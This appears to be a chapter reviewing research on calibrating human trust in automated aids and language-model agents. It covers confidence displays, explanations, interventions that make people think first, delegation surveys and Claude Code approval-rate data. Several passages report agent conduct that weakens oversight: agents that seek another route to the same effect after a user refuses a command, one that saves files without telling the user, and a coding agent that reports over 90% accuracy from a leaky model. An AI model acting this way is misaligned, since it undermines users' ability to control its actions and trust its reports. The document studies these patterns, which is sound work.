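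Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found no such caution about risky actions. They gave 73 students 16 tasks in a program for managing posts and user accounts. Some students had an assistant that could do the tasks for them, and they showed no significant tendency to avoid it for riskier operations such as deletion. The posts and accounts belonged to the experiment, so a wrong deletion would have done the students very little harm. On Patrick's account, people with so little to lose don't need much trust to delegate.

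The assistant also reduced clicking, scrolling and moving between pages, but did not make the students significantly faster. Dizon and colleagues counted the time spent wording requests, waiting for the assistant and checking the result, which are much the same burdens that Milewski and Lewis had warned about. Students may still have found the assistant worth using, since typing a sentence can be less tiring than searching through menus for the same length of time.

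## Can design bring trust into line with what a system can do?

Muir recommended several ways to calibrate users' trust, and Milewski and Lewis adapted some of them for software agents, but neither paper tested whether they work. Many researchers have since run such tests. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) screened more than 1,000 papers and found 96 with experiments that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. They left out studies that only tried to raise trust, which excluded much of the medical research. Only two of the 96 papers came from medicine.

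Some experimenters told people about a system's limits or trained them before they used it. Others added warnings, confidence displays or explanations during use, or gave feedback afterwards. These measures had mixed results. Even without them, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but some studies found that they trusted the unreliable ones too much and the reliable ones too little. People also adjusted poorly when reliability changed. In one study, users thought a system that had fallen from perfect reliability to 80% was less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along.

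None of the 96 papers reported a field study. Only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts, although many of the tasks, such as screening baggage, require expertise.

### How to tell whether calibration has improved

Most of the studies compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and counted trust as calibrated if it was higher for the more reliable system. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that people can rank the two. Suppose one aid is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and users expect 80% and 75%. They rank the aids correctly but trust the better one too little and the worse one too much. Correlations have a similar weakness. If three aids are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time and users expect 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is 50 points too low.

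Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images participants should delegate to earn the most credit. In one condition, delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating only 10 as distrust. But this measures reliance rather than trust, since someone who delegates 18 images may just want less work.

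The trust people report in questionnaires can move in a different direction from the choices they make in experiments. In a study of self-driving cars that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, telling people what a car could and couldn't do raised their trust in both a more capable car and a less capable one. They also had fewer accidents with the less capable car, perhaps because they had learned when to take over, though the ratings alone might have been read as a sign of overtrust. Records of real conversations with chatbots, by contrast, preserve what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

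Average reliance can also mislead. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users who reject its answer choose the other one.

| User | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Advice accepted in all | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of advice, good or bad | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 | 62 |
| Accepts 90% of advice, good or bad | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |
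| Can often tell when the aid is wrong | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 70 | 86 |

A design that turned the first user into the second would raise both reliance and accuracy without making the user any better at spotting the aid's mistakes. A researcher might well report this as a success, although the second user would be more accurate still by accepting all of the aid's advice. The third user relies on the aid no more than the first does, yet is more accurate than the aid alone.

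A sound test therefore needs some trials in which the aid is right and some in which it is wrong, scored separately. It also needs a group that works without the aid, to show how people perform on their own. The test is fairest when the aid is about as accurate as its users, because if it is much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more advice will look like an improvement.

### Showing how confident the system is

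A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 75% of the time cannot tell which quarter of its advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots the aid's continually updated confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence.

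Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence that a display can improve calibration, because the participants were experts and the experiment measured both their beliefs and their flying.

A confidence display can help only if the confidence it shows is informative. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which people overtrusted a system because its uncertainty cues were unreliable. Users therefore have to calibrate their trust in the display as well as in the system.

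Language models can express confidence in words, as a percentage or through a label beside the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a picture of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100. Some people saw no indicator, some saw icons for the answer's sources, and the rest saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers paired with both right and wrong answers.

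People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. The difference did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence shown affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects are small. An inaccurate confidence label would have misled people as much as an accurate one would have helped them.

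The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct, which changed people's trust far more than any label had. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, average trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. The researchers recorded only ratings, so we don't know whether anyone would have followed the wrong answer's advice to water the plant every day.

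The effect may be weak partly because people don't agree on what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and heard 85% interpreted as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

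*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people adjusted to an AI's confidence signals through repeated experience. It models this as trial-by-trial changes in baseline trust (how far they believe the system in general) and sensitivity (how much difference they think there is between high and low confidence). Someone whose aid always overstates its confidence by 20 points needs to lower their baseline trust, while someone whose aid is equally accurate when it reports 60% and 90% confidence needs to ignore the number. This learning requires feedback, and a person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may never find out that the answer was wrong.

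People may trust a model too much or too little even when it states its confidence accurately. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) makes this point and cites a study in which people trusted a model more when it expressed moderate uncertainty. Admitting some doubt may make a model seem honest. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment that highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's output. People followed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so at least part of the effect came from people being more cautious in general.

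### Explaining the advice

Many researchers hoped that explanations would let people catch an aid's mistakes, because a bad reason is a warning sign. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in the evidence for this. In the studies they reviewed, explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Those participants may have improved simply by accepting more advice, like the second user in the table above.

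Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers earned a bonus if they judged more than 90% of the reviews correctly, so they could not get it by copying the AI.

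Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer and, in some versions, also the words that supported the opposite answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Dzindolet's students had likewise trusted an aid more after an explanation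 of its errors, whether or not that trust was warranted.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make some obvious mistakes. Explanations may therefore be most dangerous when people can't check the answer themselves, which is also when they most need help.

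The researchers also tried giving reasons for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but did not become significantly more accurate. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if people can find a better one. Even so, 70% of workers on the beer task found the AI's help useful when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, so a designer relying on this survey would have concluded that the explanations worked.

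Links to sources are a kind of explanation that people can check. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when the sources barely support the answer. Many readers don't benefit from the links because they don't open them.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good an aid is. As a remedy, they borrowed the "cognitive forcing function" from medicine. A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist, interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

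In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Two versions showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed its confidence when that was low. Three other versions prompted people to think first by requiring them to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three prompts did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

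| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The prompts also did not significantly improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with a prompt. The prompts therefore seem to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. They may still be worth using if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

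Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The differences were modest. People found the system more complex with a prompt (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in it (3.72 against 3.91) and their desire to use it often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significantly lower. The conflict between approval and performance was sharper across individuals, as those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Companies that choose designs by customer satisfaction may therefore choose ones that encourage overreliance.

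The prompts also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with a prompt and 2% without. For the rest, the rate was 6% with a prompt and 3% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Interrupting people only when they seem to need it could reduce the burden on them. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020) in which a cue appeared when someone relied on a system while it was inaccurate or ignored it while it was accurate. People who received these cues did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. Like a confidence display, this method requires a good estimate of when the system is likely to be wrong.

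### The aid's manners

Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) describe an experiment with 16 people, some of them pilots, on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an aid advised them which engine readings to check for faults. Its advice was right for either six or eight malfunctions out of ten.

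The aid was also either polite or rude. The polite version gave five seconds' warning before it offered advice, kept quiet if the person was already making the check, and waited for one check to finish before suggesting another. The rude version interrupted without warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and hurried them on to the next step.

People trusted the polite aid more at both levels of reliability, and they diagnosed more faults correctly with it. They did almost as well with the polite but less reliable aid as with the rude but more reliable one. To test whether any interruption would have done the same harm, Parasuraman and Miller ran four more people with general reminders instead of specific instructions. Intrusive reminders had no significant effect, but an experiment with only four people could easily have missed an effect.

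If trust means how often people expect the advice to be right, politeness worsened calibration by raising trust without raising accuracy. On Lee and See's broader definition, some of the extra trust was deserved, because an aid that keeps breaking people's concentration does less to help them achieve their goals. A single trust rating can't separate trust in the aid's accuracy from trust in its overall helpfulness.

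Wischnewski and colleagues found mixed results from systems that apologised for errors or promised to do better. In one study, apologies and promises made a robot seem more benevolent and honest but generally did not change how capable people thought it was. If the robot's performance hasn't improved, people are right not to think it more capable, though they may have no good reason to think it more benevolent.

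Good manners can also include giving bad news. Parasuraman and Miller note that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have expected a human navigator to tell them clearly that the GPS signal was gone. The officers took the lack of any obvious warning to mean that all was well. A prominent alarm would have been more polite and would have better calibrated their trust.

### Can miscalibrated trust be useful?

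In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021), Collins and Juvina argue against always aiming for calibrated trust. If two people keep cheating each other in a repeated game, each has good evidence that the other is untrustworthy. Their distrust is well calibrated, but it keeps both their payoffs low, and they can escape only if one of them cooperates before the evidence supports it. Collins and Juvina conclude that brief overtrust is sometimes necessary to build or repair a relationship. They add that calibration takes effort, which trust is supposed to save.

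Collins and Juvina tested related predictions in a game with three partners, played by computer programs. They recruited 44 people and excluded 11 whose choices looked erratic. In each round, a participant could keep 40 points or send some to the partners. At first, an available partner returned three points for every one sent. Points sent to an unavailable partner came back unchanged. One partner was available every round, one about every third round and one about every sixth. After 70 rounds, all three began returning, on average, only what they had received.

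Participants sent more to the partner who was always available, although all three were equally generous. Collins and Juvina interpreted this as undertrust of the other two, but people with perfectly calibrated trust would have sent everything to the constant partner, who returned 3 points for each point sent. A point sent to the partner available every third round returned an average of (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1), or about 1.7 points, and a point sent to the rarest partner returned about 1.3. Participants also rated the less available partners as less trustworthy in a questionnaire, which is better evidence of undertrust, though some may have counted availability as part of being trustworthy.

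When the constant partner became less generous, participants seemed to shift some points to the others for a while. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to develop trust with partners whom participants had previously distrusted. It could equally be a sensible response to the evidence, because those partners had still been returning three points for one when participants last dealt with them. A footnote acknowledges that the increase was too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect.

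The argument about the two cheats is stronger than the experiment, but it depends on a partner who responds to being trusted. A fixed formula for predicting students' grades will not improve if someone gives it another chance, although Maes's interface agents might have improved, because they learned from their users. Even then, the user doesn't have to overestimate the agent. She can test it while believing that it will probably fail. She then relies on it more than its record justifies, but her trust is still calibrated. Collins and Juvina miss this possibility because they treat the points people send as a measure of trust.

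### Can trust get in the way?

In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation to take the shorter path and is hurt in a storm. They argue that calibration has limits, and also that a focus on trust hinders alignment between people and AI. They mean alignment in both directions, in which people and systems work out goals and uncertainties together.

They distinguish three levels of decision. At the lowest, the hiker chooses a path. Above that, he chooses how to decide, for example by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating the choice to a program. At the top, he works out his goals and options. Calibrated trust helps him with one question at the middle level, whether the program is trustworthy enough to make the choice. If designers treat this as the whole problem, they will build programs that offer one answer for the user to accept or reject, and nobody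 will ask whether the hiker cares more about speed or shelter.

This is a good argument against using calibration as the only measure of a decision aid, but it doesn't show that calibrated trust does harm. The hiker would have been no safer if he had misjudged how well the program measures distance. He needed what Lee and See call functional specificity, which here means trusting the program about distance but not about safety. He would then at least have known that his question was still open, though not how to answer it.

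The objection is harder to answer when nobody can say which advice was right. Researchers then cannot score right and wrong advice separately, and they may be tempted to replace the real decision with a simpler one that has known correct answers.

Benk and Sokol report no experiment, so the claim that trust hinders alignment remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers could give some hikers a recommended path with an accurate statement of its reliability, and give others a program that first asked what they wanted to avoid. The researchers would then have to decide which group had chosen better. Benk and Sokol would judge how the hikers decided as well as the result, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call a choice successful if it ended in a head injury.

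## How do people decide what to hand over to language-model agents?

Most of the aids in these experiments gave one kind of answer to one kind of question. A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The same agent may book a flight and later rewrite a spreadsheet. Researchers have run few controlled studies of trust in such agents so far, but a company that sells one has published some records of how its customers use it.

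### Plans that look right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, including changing money, paying off a credit card and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and worked in a simulation, so no money moved. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as an instruction to a banking program with the amount and currency filled in.

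One group only watched the agent. A second could edit the plan, a third could correct or replace each action before the agent took it, and a fourth could do both. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. Their trust in a plan counted as calibrated if they said yes to a plan the researchers rated flawless, or no to any other plan.

The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, and because the agent could take only one action per step, it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule. These are the results for the group that only watched:

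| Task | The agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing money | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

In the two groups that could not edit plans, participants trusted flawed and sound plans equally often, 87% of the time on average. Their trust in plans was calibrated in about half of all cases, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

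He et al. had expected people to judge a plan more critically if they could edit it. Of the 121 participants who could, 104 changed at least one plan, but calibration on the three flawed tasks stayed between 7% and 27%. Some of their edits made sound plans worse. In the alarm task, the share of correct results was 95% among those who only watched and 75% among those who could edit the plan but not the actions. In the currency task, the corresponding shares were 0% and 10%.

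Letting people correct the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. It raised the share of correct results on that task from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, people who could intervene at both stages got 56% right, only slightly more than the 54% for those who only watched. They also found the work more demanding and were less confident in the results. Their lower confidence was not specific to the faulty plans, so it was not a useful warning.

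A weakness of the calibration measure is that participants judged whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome and still counted as miscalibrated. The reverse happened with the Japan plan, which was flawless but nearly always failed. Trust also matched actual outcomes poorly, since between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan while success rates ranged from 0% to 98%.

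He and his colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible: each was clear, orderly and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The operators of the milk plant could check a suspicious reading against the level in a vat, but someone reading a plan has to compare it with the request step by step, and a well-written plan gives little sign that this is necessary.

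### One agent, many tasks

In Muir and Moray's study, operators who distrusted one function of a pump also lost trust in its other function, but not in separate equipment. Users see a language-model agent as a single piece of equipment, however many jobs it does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether users' expectations carry over from one job to the next.

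Researchers asked 240 American adults to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about photographs, with what appeared to be the same assistant available for all three tasks. They had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

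For every 10 points more accuracy people expected from the assistant at the end of one task, they expected about 3 points more at the start of the next. Two people who finish a task expecting 90% and 50% accuracy would therefore begin the next one about 12 points apart, although the assistant will perform equally well for both. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacks functional specificity.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. Participants did not know that the three accuracies were unrelated, and seeing a system do well on one task gives some reason to expect more of it on others. But even a sensible amount of carry-over can mislead people when accuracy differs by 60 points between tasks.

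Within each task, people changed their expectations in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes:

change = (result − current expectation) / (n + t).

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one, and n is the weight of the person's initial expectation, measured in answers. The researchers worked out n by asking people what they would expect after one more right answer and after one more wrong one.

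Suppose someone starts with an expectation of 80% and an n of 4, and the assistant gets three answers wrong in a row. Under the formula, the expectation should drop to 64% after the first error and 46% after the third. Participants moved only about half as far as they should have, so this person would be at about 72% after one error and 63% after three. People who begin with too low an opinion of an agent will also be slow to raise it.

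People can still trust the same agent more on some tasks than on others. In the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, students trusted their agent least when it emailed a professor, and about equally on the other four tasks. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people carry over their opinion of an agent's competence from one task to the next, while their wish to control it depends on the task. But the students also rated the email as the least successful result (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so a weaker result may explain some of the lower trust.

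The students objected to undisclosed actions even when little was at stake. Eight of the 20 were surprised that when asked for a schedule, the agent had also saved a file in their folder. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

### Work that the user cannot judge

Participants in the assistant experiment saw the correct answer after every round. People who give an agent a larger piece of work seldom have a correct answer to compare the result with, and may lack the knowledge to check it themselves. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company in this position. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers.

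Each participant had 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, an exercise the company had used in hiring data scientists. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction, and reported an accuracy of 90% or more.

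This accuracy doesn't show that the model can predict who leaves. Suppose the agent labels everyone who sends few emails and attends few meetings as "leaving". A model given each person's email and meeting counts can reproduce that label almost perfectly without containing any information about who actually leaves.

Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of these models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four had substantial expertise in data science. Only two participants in the whole study recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

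People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the agent (0.53), but their work was no more complete or sound. The link between trust and confidence is fairly secure even with 20 people, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.86. The absence of a link between trust and quality is less certain, because a sample this small could easily miss a moderate one.

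People who left more to the agent completed more of the exercise but understood less of it. One designer pasted the instructions into the agent and produced all four required parts, but could not explain how the model worked. Another spent the session asking the agent questions and built almost nothing. Experts understood their work better than novices on average, scoring 51% against 22% on the researchers' questions. But expertise helped only when people used it to examine what the agent was doing, and three of the eight experts scored zero.

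Novices delegated even when they distrusted the AI, because they had no better way to do the task. The designer who was least comfortable with delegating said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." This designer delegated anyway, and reported high mental load and the lowest possible confidence in the result. The drivers who trusted neither the automated hazard signs nor themselves faced the same double bind.

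People did not always delegate the way they said they did. Before the session, they rated on a five-point scale how much of their usual work they kept for themselves, and two researchers later rated the recordings on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The experts' own ratings were about right on average. The session's task was unfamiliar rather than part of their usual work, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, Ma and colleagues' results give good reason not to use surveys about delegation to predict behaviour.

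### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. All had used AI before, and more than half used language models at least daily. Each person read nine task descriptions, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, assuming it could do the whole task.

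| Area of life | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) | Would hand over nothing | Would hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People disagreed about personal finance in a way the average doesn't show. Almost as many answers favoured handing over everything as favoured handing over nothing. Across all nine areas, 15% of answers favoured complete automation and 16% favoured none.

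Respondents wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Trust had the strongest link, and each additional point on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. But people answered both questions about the same imaginary agent within minutes, so the survey can't show that trust came first. Concern about privacy varied between areas but did not help predict how much people would delegate once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

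Some of the reluctance is unrelated to calibration. Although people were asked to suppose that the system could do the whole task, those who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling still wanted to hand over less. A person who enjoys planning holidays loses something by delegating to an agent that plans them perfectly. This person's reluctance is reasonable, and Muir's remedies would not change it, because they work by helping people see how good a machine is.

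Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people would want the AI to do the task, and conclude that respondents often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the last word. People asked the agent to carry out the task or produce the finished result in 48% of the usable answers, and asked for help or collaboration in 66%, with some asking for both. They explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did in only 8.8%. Perhaps people take that kind of control for granted until an agent acts without asking. After seeing the agent send an email, the students in Pochampally's study agreed strongly (4.60 out of 5) that they would prefer to approve important actions.

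### What users of a working agent do

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a kind of command. The 97% therefore excludes many actions that users had stopped checking. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

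Users who approve 97% of an agent's commands may still be paying attention, just as doctors who often override warnings may still be considering them. Telling careful users from careless ones would require knowing how many of the harmful commands each user stopped.

The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to refuse. A plan appears once and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, whereas requests to run a command arrive by the dozen and concern whether a line of code is safe. Rejecting a plan may also be an ordinary way of asking for a better one. Programmers also have to live with what the agent does to their own projects. Participants in He's study accepted nearly all the plans they saw, but they were working on tasks someone else had invented, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result.

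In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar approval requests, growing less careful over time and skipping reviews when they were in a hurry. They had also stopped reading the agents' logs because of fatigue or the amount of information, yet they still wanted a permanent record of what the agents had done. These accounts show that people approve some requests without reading them, but not how many.

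Refusing an agent's request also achieves less than ignoring a decision aid. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. A doctor who dismisses a recommended drug doesn't have to reject it again, but a programmer who refuses one command may be asked a minute later to approve a different one with the same effect.

Users hand over more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting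 the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Letting an agent run and interrupting it when necessary would be supervisory control as Sheridan described it. The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily contradict Muir and Moray's finding that people monitor automation less as they come to trust it. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, and so has little need to interrupt. Users who approve actions automatically lose that option, which may be the only reason they interrupt more. The rise in automatic approval may not mean that individuals changed, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

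These records have a major advantage over the experiments because they cover people who have had more time to learn how the tool behaves. A separate analysis by Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, far more than a student gets in a 45-minute session. But these users are also unusual, because a programmer can often run a piece of code to find out whether it works, which nobody can do with a letter to a landlord.

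### What should trust in an agent match?

Calibrated trust matches a system's reliability, which is harder to pin down for a language-model agent than for a pump. In He's experiment, everyone in the group that only watched gave the agent the same request for a TV repair, and the agent followed the same plan. It succeeded for 44% of them and failed for the rest. One person's success was therefore poor evidence of what would happen next time. If users tried it twice, 19% would see two successes in a row.

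Users need to know how consistent an agent is as well as how often it succeeds, and an average success rate doesn't show consistency. Suppose one agent always books trains correctly and always gets hotels wrong, while another has an even chance with either. Both succeed half the time. A user can soon learn to give the first agent only the trains, but can't divide the work this way with the second. The difference resembles the one between constant and variable errors in the milk plant.

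Users also need to know whether a model declines to answer or guesses when it lacks a fact. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16, while the second gives two wrong answers and declines 38. When the first model gives an answer, it is right 71% of the time, compared with 97% for the second. Users should trust the second model's answers much more, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly, but they may not be able to tell from the wording of a fluent answer which kind of model wrote it.

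A record of past performance goes out of date when a company replaces the model behind an agent. Suppose the new model can answer more questions correctly than the old one but also guesses more often. Someone who had learned over several weeks that the old model's answers were nearly always right would be wrong to trust the new one as much, even if it was better at most tasks. Operators of the milk plant could assume that they were working with the same pump from one day to the next. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people adjust poorly when a system's reliability changes, and a new model can change an agent's reliability at many tasks at once, raising it for some and lowering it for others.

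Research ages in the same way. He's experiment used GPT-3.5, which made mistakes that newer models would avoid, so its error rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The finding that people overlook plausible errors may last longer. Ma's participants used the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of those who finished a model still missed a serious flaw. If errors become rarer, people may get even worse at noticing them, as the participants in the flight simulator did when the automation's reliability was constant.

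### Earlier findings tested on agents

John Lee and Moray's finding about self-confidence has had the clearest test. They modelled the choice between automatic and manual control as depending on trust minus self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. Each 10-point increase in the accuracy people expected of the assistant raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while each 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If both rise by the same amount, the effects nearly cancel, much as Lee and Moray's equation implies. However, the assistant was scripted, and delegating meant only accepting its answer to a question.

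Studies of agents have tested the effects of faults less thoroughly. When the scripted assistant made random errors, people lowered their expectations. None of these studies compares constant errors with unpredictable ones, or introduces a fault, removes it and tracks how far trust recovers, as Muir, Moray and Lee did with the pump. Recovery matters for agents because people who stop using one after a week of errors will not see the next model do better.

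The evidence on control is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use a forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts a little. In the study by He, participants who could change far more than that trusted the agent no more than those who only watched, and were less confident in the results. But unlike Dietvorst's participants, everyone in He's study had to use the agent, so control might still make people more willing to choose one.

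The only evidence for gradual handover comes from usage records. The rise in automatic approval among Claude Code's users looks like what Maes and Kozierok hoped for when they let people hand over one kind of task after another. But their agents started out knowing almost nothing and learned by watching the user, so people were supposed to give them more permission as they became more competent. Claude Code's permissions grow even though it can do nearly everything on the first day. A company could test whether the gradual approach helps by giving some new users broad permissions at once and others a few at a time. In the tenth week, it would plant the same harmless but obvious mistakes for every user and count how many each group caught.
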